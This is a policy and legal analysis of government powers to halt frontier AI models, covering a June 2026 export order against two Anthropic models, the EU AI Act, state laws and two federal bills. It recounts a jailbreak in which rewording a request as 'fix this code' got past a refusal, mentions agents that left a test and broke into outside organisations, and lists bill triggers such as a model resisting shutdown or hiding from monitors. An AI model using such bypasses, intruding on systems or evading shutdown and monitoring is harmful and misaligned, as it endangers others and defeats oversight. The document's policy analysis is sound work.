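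Inspectors let an agency gather its own evidence. The NRC has long stationed inspectors at operating reactors, and the pathogen programme's inspectors can demand access to laboratories and their records. AI developers mostly decide what outsiders may see. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, as Perez recounts. These evaluators would partly fill the role of inspectors, but a company that admits them voluntarily can also ask them to leave. To fill it fully, they would need a legal right to stay and permission to report to the government.

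Agreed measurements let an inspector act without a long argument. For example, federal rules require the operator of an underground coal mine to withdraw miners from a working area when methane reaches 1.5%. AI has no equivalent, and developers write their own thresholds. A standard cyber range with fixed rules would come closest, although it would soon become too easy for newer models. An agency can use an emergency power without a fixed number, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX, but it then has to explain its judgement in writing.

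An order also needs to identify exactly what must stop. The FAA named two aircraft models, and aircraft of the same model have nearly the same design. The export order of June 2026 likewise named two AI models, so Anthropic knew what it had to withdraw. Hosted models are in one respect easier to repair than aircraft, because the developer can update every copy at once. In 2023, according to Perez, Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autosteer feature by sending a software update, without taking any off the road. Open-weight models are much harder to identify, since users can modify and rename them until nobody can tell whether a given copy falls under the order.

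Finally, whatever is stopped needs a safe state to be left in. An aircraft can stay on the ground and a pathogen in a locked freezer, but sometimes stopping is dangerous. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes set. Firefighters put out a fire in its locomotive and shut the engine down, as railway instructions required. This cut the air supply to the other brakes, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canadian and US regulators responded with orders on how to secure parked trains.

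A hosted model has a reasonably safe state, in which the weights stay in secure storage and nobody can send requests. Someone could still steal the weights, so an order should require protection against theft, as the pathogen rules do. If the model is running agents, someone also has to make sure they don't leave an important task half-finished. An open-weight model has no safe state, because nobody can switch off all the copies.

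### The case for and against the analogy

These laws show that stopping an activity first and holding the hearing later is an ordinary part of US regulation, and the Supreme Court has upheld the practice in some circumstances. An agency may also act before it has fully proved its case, as the FAA did when it grounded an entire fleet because of a possible shared cause. The procedure for an emergency AI order would therefore have precedent, even if the agency lacked a statute authorizing the order.

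The argument against the analogy is that regulators in other industries have much better evidence. Before the FAA acted, two aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, and the agency had flight data and decades of accident investigations to help interpret it. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so an agency would have to rely on tests.

This objection is only partly convincing, because the NRC and the pathogen programme stop work when safeguards fail, without waiting for a disaster. However, they can point to binding requirements the operator has broken. Experience with reactors and laboratories shaped those requirements, and Congress gave the agencies power to enforce them. If Congress set minimum safeguards for frontier models, an agency could prove that a developer had breached them without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. It would still be hard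 to decide what those safeguards should be.

When airlines ground one type of aircraft, passengers move to others that are probably safer, but attackers who lose access to one AI model may move to another that is just as dangerous.

Courts have been sceptical of agencies that respond to an emergency by stopping a whole industry. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that a federal judge blocked the suspension, criticising the department for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department then issued a second order with the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An agency that wants to suspend several AI models should test each one, so that it does not have to rely on an incident at one company to justify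 restricting the others.

### The powers compared

None of these laws appears to provide government compensation to a business stopped by a lawful emergency order, so the last column shows who normally bears the cost.

| Power | Who decides | Legal standard | Hearing or review | How long it lasts | How operation resumes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding an aircraft | FAA Administrator | An emergency related to air safety that requires immediate action | Afterwards, in a court of appeals | Until the FAA lifts it | Approved repairs, with any training and maintenance the FAA requires | Airlines and the manufacturer |
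| Immediately effective nuclear order | NRC | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was wilful | Afterwards, with an early ruling generally within 15 days | Until the NRC changes it or sets it aside | The NRC accepts the corrections | The plant's owner |
| Suspending a pathogen laboratory | CDC or the Agriculture Department | The laboratory breaks the rules, or suspension is necessary to protect health and safety | Appeal afterwards | Until officials reinstate the registration | The laboratory corrects the violations | The laboratory |
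| Suspending a food facility | FDA Commissioner | A reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death | Normally within two business days afterwards | Until the FDA lifts it | The company corrects the problem to the FDA's satisfaction | The company |
| Suspending a drug's approval | Secretary of Health and Human Services | An imminent hazard to public health | Expedited hearing afterwards | Until a final decision on the drug | The government restores the approval | The manufacturer |
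| Clearing a mine | The inspector on site | A condition likely to cause death or serious harm before anyone can correct it | Afterwards, before an independent commission | Until the danger has gone | An inspector confirms that it has gone | The operator, including some of the miners' wages |
| Emergency air-pollution order | EPA | An imminent and substantial endangerment | Afterwards, in court | Up to 60 days, unless the EPA sues | The owner meets the terms of the order or judgment | The owner |
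| Imminent-hazard lawsuit over a consumer product | A federal judge, at the government's request | An imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury | Normally before the order | As long as the judge decides | The manufacturer meets the terms of the judgment or settlement | The manufacturer |

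## Stopping a model with existing federal powers

Frontier models do not need a federal licence that officials could suspend, so on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were offline within five hours, but it is doubtful whether export law covers a model that never leaves its developer's servers.

### The order of 12 June

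Anthropic released the models on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company, who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and received no objection.

That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to CEPA, a Washington policy institute, Fable 5 refused to review some code for security flaws, so the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models.

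The White House and Anthropic disagree about what officials asked for the next day. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats a senior White House official's remark to Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's side says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. When Anthropic said on calls that day that other models could do the same, officials may have taken this as a refusal to fix the bypass.

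The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central demand that Anthropic obtain a licence before any export or transfer of two models to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers people in the United States who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and had no end date. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

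The department lifted the order in stages. A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed blocked until a third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, and it returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Even after the licence requirement ended, it kept Mythos 5 limited to selected organisations and continued to coordinate wider access with the government.

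Much of this account comes from Anthropic or from unnamed sources. The first letter is public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Amazon's report, the government's own risk assessment and the names in the annex do not appear to be public. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked the department to provide by 26 June its evidence and its criteria for lifting the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The department does not appear to have published a reply.

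### How export law reached the models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve military purposes. Its Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act through detailed regulations. To stop a model, the bureau has to establish four things:

1. The model is something the law covers. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item.
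2. Someone is exporting it. An export can be a shipment abroad. It can also be a deemed export, in which someone releases technology to a foreign person inside the United States and the law treats this as an export to that person's home country.
3. The export needs a licence. The bureau normally imposes this requirement by publishing a rule. With an "is informed" letter, it can impose the requirement on one company immediately.
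4. The legal ground for the letter fits the facts. The June letter cited a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It also cited a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The June letter instead covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule so broadly, but says the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department's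 fear some factual basis.

The emerging-technology ground raises a separate problem, because the Act requires interagency review and public notice before the department identifies such a technology. The House members asked whether the department had completed both. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, because "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications do. His explanation doesn't answer the House members' question, which was about how the department identifies an emerging technology.

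### Whether using a hosted model exports anything

When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back, while the weights stay on the servers. The government could argue that Anthropic exports the weights, the answers or access to the running model, and each argument would justify a different order.

| What the government says is exported | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
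|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who get certain kinds of help | The June letter identified no such answers |
| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | The bureau has long treated remote use of software as outside export law |

Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit because they are the technology itself. But controlling the weights would not have stopped customers from using Fable 5, and it could have excluded foreign researchers whom Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

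His more ambitious argument is that a model's answer may itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use controlled software for cyberattacks. The department could then defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, provided that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers. On this reading, the order's legality depends partly on how well the safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed.

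*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, replies that the letter restricted the models without mentioning individual answers or naming any controlled item that those answers would help someone make. The essay also cites the bureau's 2016 statement that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and an answer that nobody has requested yet is at most potential access.

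The shutdown depended on the third argument, that access is itself an export, which is the weakest. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export law if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies rely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June. An agency can change its interpretation, but courts generally expect it to acknowledge and explain the change.

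The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in large numbers and trains another model on them. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. If users can extract a model's abilities through its answers, access begins to resemble a transfer. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes it. But that exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States, and sending a copy of a program abroad can still be an export. The comparison therefore helps foreign users in the United States more than users abroad.

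The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to settle doubts about what existing law covers. Even if the bill became law, the bureau would still have to show that the model is an item the regulations cover.

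An order confined to the weights would probably have survived these objections, but it would not have stopped public use. The Next Web (2026) reports that one customer, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to set the actual order aside. Mayer Brown suggests that in future cases the bureau could instead publish a temporary control with technical thresholds. This would take longer than a letter, but it would apply the same test to every developer.

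### Other federal routes

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. In one respect it suits hosted models better than export law does, because the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Act bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. It also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter and would give the government little basis for restricting American users.

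A 2019 executive order let the Commerce Department block technology linked to foreign adversaries from entering American networks. The resulting rules were designed to control what comes into the country, so they don't fit an American company that sells its own model. A model hosted by a Chinese company would be a more natural target.

The Defense Production Act lets the President make companies put government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The Act is mainly meant to get things produced. The government could argue that it needs a developer's computing capacity for defence work, but it would have to prove that need, and showing that the model is dangerous would not be enough. The Act's power to demand information from industry is more useful. President Biden's 2023 executive order used that power to make developers report on their largest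 training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress periodically renews it, so an agency should first check that the provision it wants is still in force.

### Voluntary review under pressure

The Commerce Department sent its first letter ten days after Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary testing scheme. Under the scheme, developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The scheme applies to "covered frontier models", which the government identifies using benchmarks. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) notes that the benchmarks did not exist yet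 and might be classified once they did. If so, a developer might not know in advance whether its model was covered.

The June letter did not contradict the executive order, which disclaims mandatory licensing and preclearance but does not remove the Commerce Department's powers under other laws. But the letter made the scheme less voluntary in practice. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's process. When the department lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the government's role in terms that fit a licensing agency. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quoted him as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

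OpenAI knew of this example when it launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the letter. At the government's request, it released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step and expected a wider release within weeks. The government does not appear to have issued a formal order. A request can be quicker than an order and easier to adjust, but it depends on the company agreeing, leaves a court little to review, and need not include any published conditions for release.

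On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and gives no agency the power to stop a model. An auditor's findings could still be useful evidence for an order under another law, if the government is entitled to see them.

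### How well the procedure worked

The government had serious reasons to act. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards, and a company that officials trusted had shown them how to bypass those safeguards. In the government's view, Anthropic then dismissed the problem. A source familiar with officials' thinking told Axios that the company was overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the bypass or pausing access. David Sacks, the White House adviser, denied that the order was connected to the company's dispute with the Pentagon, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

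Officials also had doubts about how Anthropic chose who could use its most powerful models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later added about 50. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. This dispute may explain why the order covered Mythos 5, even though the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards.

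The government acted about a day after Jassy's call, and that speed would be a considerable strength in a real emergency. But the Post also reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. That supports Kessler's statement that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", but it also makes the 90-minute deadline harder to defend, because officials could have raised their concerns during the weeks of testing before release.

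The evidence, which officials reportedly presented only orally, is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the demonstration the company reviewed had found a few minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic later added that Fable 5 had also, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. It says that every other model in its own tests, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought that the government's response went far beyond what the report supported.

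Kessler said that the government makes its own assessments, and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is responsible for them. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the center's conclusion undercuts the main reason for the order, since the old safeguards were in place on 12 June. Outsiders can't check either claim without the center's findings. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the administration told the center to stop publishing while the order was carried out. He is a critic of the shutdown, but is inclined to believe people who saw the security briefings.

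The disagreement over rival models is partly about two different capabilities, so both sides can be right. An official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set, which is a claim about the underlying model. Anthropic claimed only that weaker models could match the abilities the bypass released. To justify suspending Fable 5 but not its rivals, the government needed evidence that the bypass, or an extension of it, could release abilities that only Mythos had, and it has not published any.

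Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes users beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. The June bypass shows how difficult scoring can be. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique behind it would score low on the first two measures. It might score high on the other two, because it took little more than an ordinary request. Officials who simply added up the scores could treat a trivial bypass as a moderate danger, so an agency should first ask whether the jailbreak gives users anything new.

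The order's scope is the easiest part to criticise. The legal ground was military intelligence in a few named countries, yet the order covered allied governments, Anthropic's foreign engineers and, in practice, every American user. In principle, the department could have issued a narrower order requiring Anthropic to widen Fable 5's cybersecurity filter temporarily while it trained a better one. Customers would have lost some harmless coding help but kept the rest of the model.

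More than 80 security leaders objected that the shutdown took tools from defenders without removing the danger. As evidence of how much such models can help, Krikorian cites the Firefox team, which fixed 271 bugs in one release with the earlier Mythos Preview. By late May, Anthropic had counted 1,596 flaws disclosed across 281 open-source projects, but the projects had patched only 97, or about 6%. Krikorian acknowledges that the shortage is of people to check reports and write repairs. A short interruption in finding new flaws therefore probably hurt defenders less than the 1,596 disclosures suggest, although losing the models would have immediately affected teams that were using them to write repairs.

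## Laws written to restrict or stop AI models

The European Union has passed a law for stopping AI models, but Congress has not. Several American states require developers to report on the dangers of their models. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system. None of them fully settles how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may run again.

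A useful test of these laws is a hypothetical case in which evaluators find, before a company releases a new model, that it gives people serious help with a biological weapon. Nobody has been harmed yet, and the model has not acted against anyone's instructions.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the main law in force. Its strictest rules for models cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning highly capable models that could do significant damage across the EU to public health, safety, security or society. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths for such damage. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their systemic risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents.

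The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to take these steps:

1. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information from the developer.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model for this purpose. It may do this if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk.
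3. It can negotiate with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.
4. Under Article 93, it can request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
5. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer.

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

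The Act does not clearly require the Commission to take every step in order. It requires an evaluation only before measures to reduce a systemic risk, so the Commission could in principle request a withdrawal without an evaluation. A court would probably then ask why a milder measure was not enough. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though the Commission can skip this in an urgent case. The developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

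So far the Commission appears to have used only its power to request information. The first requests went out in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

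In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke publicly about the requests on security. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' agents had broken into outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. If the Commission acted on that view, a statement like OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra could itself prompt a request under Article 93.

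The Act's main weakness in the hypothetical case is that it excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will cause legal disputes. The companies can argue that affecting a market is different from selling a model there. The Commission's best reply may be that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although OpenAI never meant its test to reach the real world.

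The Commission therefore probably could not restrict the hypothetical model while the developer was still testing it. Once the developer offered the model in the EU, the test result could be enough to justify a restriction, even without an incident. A withdrawal would apply only to the EU market, so users elsewhere would keep their access.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon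 of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

That definition fits the hypothetical model well, but SB 53's remedies are mild. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and send summaries to the state describing the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and the developer can defend itself and appeal as in any other civil case. SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a model. The developer's reports could still help someone using another law, because they are dated evidence of what the developer knew.

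New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That prohibition was the part of the bill closest to a power to stop a model, but the legislature dropped it after negotiations with the governor and largely adopted California's approach. The final law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

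Illinois' SB 315 belongs to the same group. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill lists SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related frontier safety statutes. The bill would override state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Perez, state AI laws generally impose duties to report, assess or disclose.

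California came close to having that power in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy they controlled. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction to try to block the hypothetical model before its release.

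Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings, and that it could create a false sense of security about smaller models. His point about smaller models is good, because a specialised biological model can be dangerous and cheap to train. His point about risky settings is less convincing for biological weapons, since a model that can help make one is dangerous wherever a malicious user can access it.

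### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in July 2026. The text that Lieu's office published covers AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial use.

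The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Claude Fable 5 was three days old when the Commerce Department acted against it, so it had earned nothing the year before. A court might read the test as counting a company's revenue from all its large models, but the wording is ambiguous. The Department of Homeland Security could clarify it, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that. A developer that only publishes its models' weights may also fall outside the bill, since it doesn't host anything.

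Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend a particular account or pattern of use. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which is any of the following, if it occurs outside red-teaming or other structured testing:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
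- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and could go as far as a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm its compliance. The department would verify compliance by inspection or other means and report to Congress. Because the company would have to preserve the weights, the department could not order it to delete the model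 in an emergency.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order while it waits. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no end date for orders and no conditions for lifting them, so a company that had fixed the problem might have to ask the court to end the shutdown.

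After notice and a chance for a hearing, the department could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation and up to $20 million for each day it defied an emergency order. For a company that only just met the revenue test, 25 days of defiance could bring $500 million in fines, as much as the system had earned in the previous year. The Attorney General could also sue for other relief.

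### Why a test result would not trigger it

The department could not use its emergency power against the hypothetical model. The evidence comes from structured testing, which the bill excludes, and none of the four incidents has happened. The model answered the evaluators' questions and did not hide anything, resist shutdown or hurt anyone. The developer would also not meet the bill's test for a covered company, because it has not yet offered the model to anyone else. The department could change that test by rule, but it has no power to change the list of incidents.

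If the developer released the model and a customer bypassed its safeguards to get the same help, the testing exclusion would no longer apply. One of the bill's examples of loss of control is a system behaving contrary to its developer's instructions in a high-stakes context, and the department could argue that a jailbroken model fits. The developer would answer that the model was pursuing the customer's goal and had none of its own. If a court agreed, the department would have to wait for 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, and then prove that the model's conduct had caused the harm.

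The sponsors present the bill as broader than this. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) states that the bill addresses the problems behind both the June export order and the Hugging Face intrusion, as well as future cases of insufficient guardrails. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, Lieu said at an October conference that companies must be able to turn off a system that has "capabilities you did not expect". The bill would require companies to have that ability, but it would not let the government order them to use it because of a capability alone. In June, officials knew of a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found, but there was no known incident of the kind the bill requires.

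The Hugging Face case is harder. Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would cover it, because the intrusion began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment before they attacked another company. But it would still have to address the bill's requirement that the company offer the system to others.

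Requiring an incident avoids false alarms and gives developers less reason to skip testing, but it is a poor rule for biological weapons. Congress could add a fifth trigger that allows orders when there is credible evidence, reproduced by an independent team, that a model gives serious help with a mass-casualty weapon. It could limit those orders to a few weeks unless a judge extended them.

### The FRONTIER Act

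A rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would cover the hypothetical case. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if no incident has happened. The power would cover development and internal use as well as release, so the Secretary could stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights. It would apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whatever their revenue.

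The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, but adds help with cyber weapons. The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Since catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk, the Secretary could argue that it is enough for the risk to exist now, even if the attack might be years away. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, reads it more narrowly and wants the government to have tools to act before a catastrophe is imminent. A court might well agree with Fathom that "imminent" has to mean something, so Congress should settle the point in the bill's text.

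The bill also limits the argument that other models can do the same. It excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only if the source is not a general-purpose AI model, so a developer could not use that exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers. The developer could still argue that help from a public chatbot is "publicly available", because the bill only counts weapons assistance that is not publicly available.

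The Secretary could act in two stages, first with a provisional order and then with a final one. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. It can apply for a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application. At the hearing, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence", the same phrase the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making new findings. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it.

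Only a final order could receive ordinary court review, first in the federal district court in Washington and then in the D.C. Circuit. Until then, judges could hear only constitutional claims. The June export order lasted 19 days, so if the Secretary had issued it as a provisional order under this bill, it could have begun and ended without any judge reviewing the evidence. That is a serious weakness in a power that can take a company's main product off the market. A quick court hearing within the 45 days would correct it with little loss of safety.

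Anyone who violated an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. Orders would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer evade them, which could include a cloud provider. They would normally cover modified versions of the model too.

The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The Kill Switch Act lacks this source of evidence and relies mainly on the company's own incident reports and the department's investigations.

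The FRONTIER Act would also become the only federal law that officials, including the President, could use to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use export controls for that purpose, though they might claim another ground, such as foreign military intelligence. As introduced, the Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover.

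### How much harm counts

| Law or bill | Harm that counts | Can officials or a court stop a model before the harm happens? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Significant harm across the EU, with no minimum number | Yes, once the model is on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No, the law has no power to stop a model |
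| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or, for some kinds of conduct, at least $500 million in damage | Yes, by court order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Only if one of the other three incidents has occurred |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Yes |

The Kill Switch Act sets the lowest numerical thresholds for deaths or damage, but it is the strictest in one respect because the harm must already have occurred. The other laws with numerical thresholds cover harm that a model might cause.

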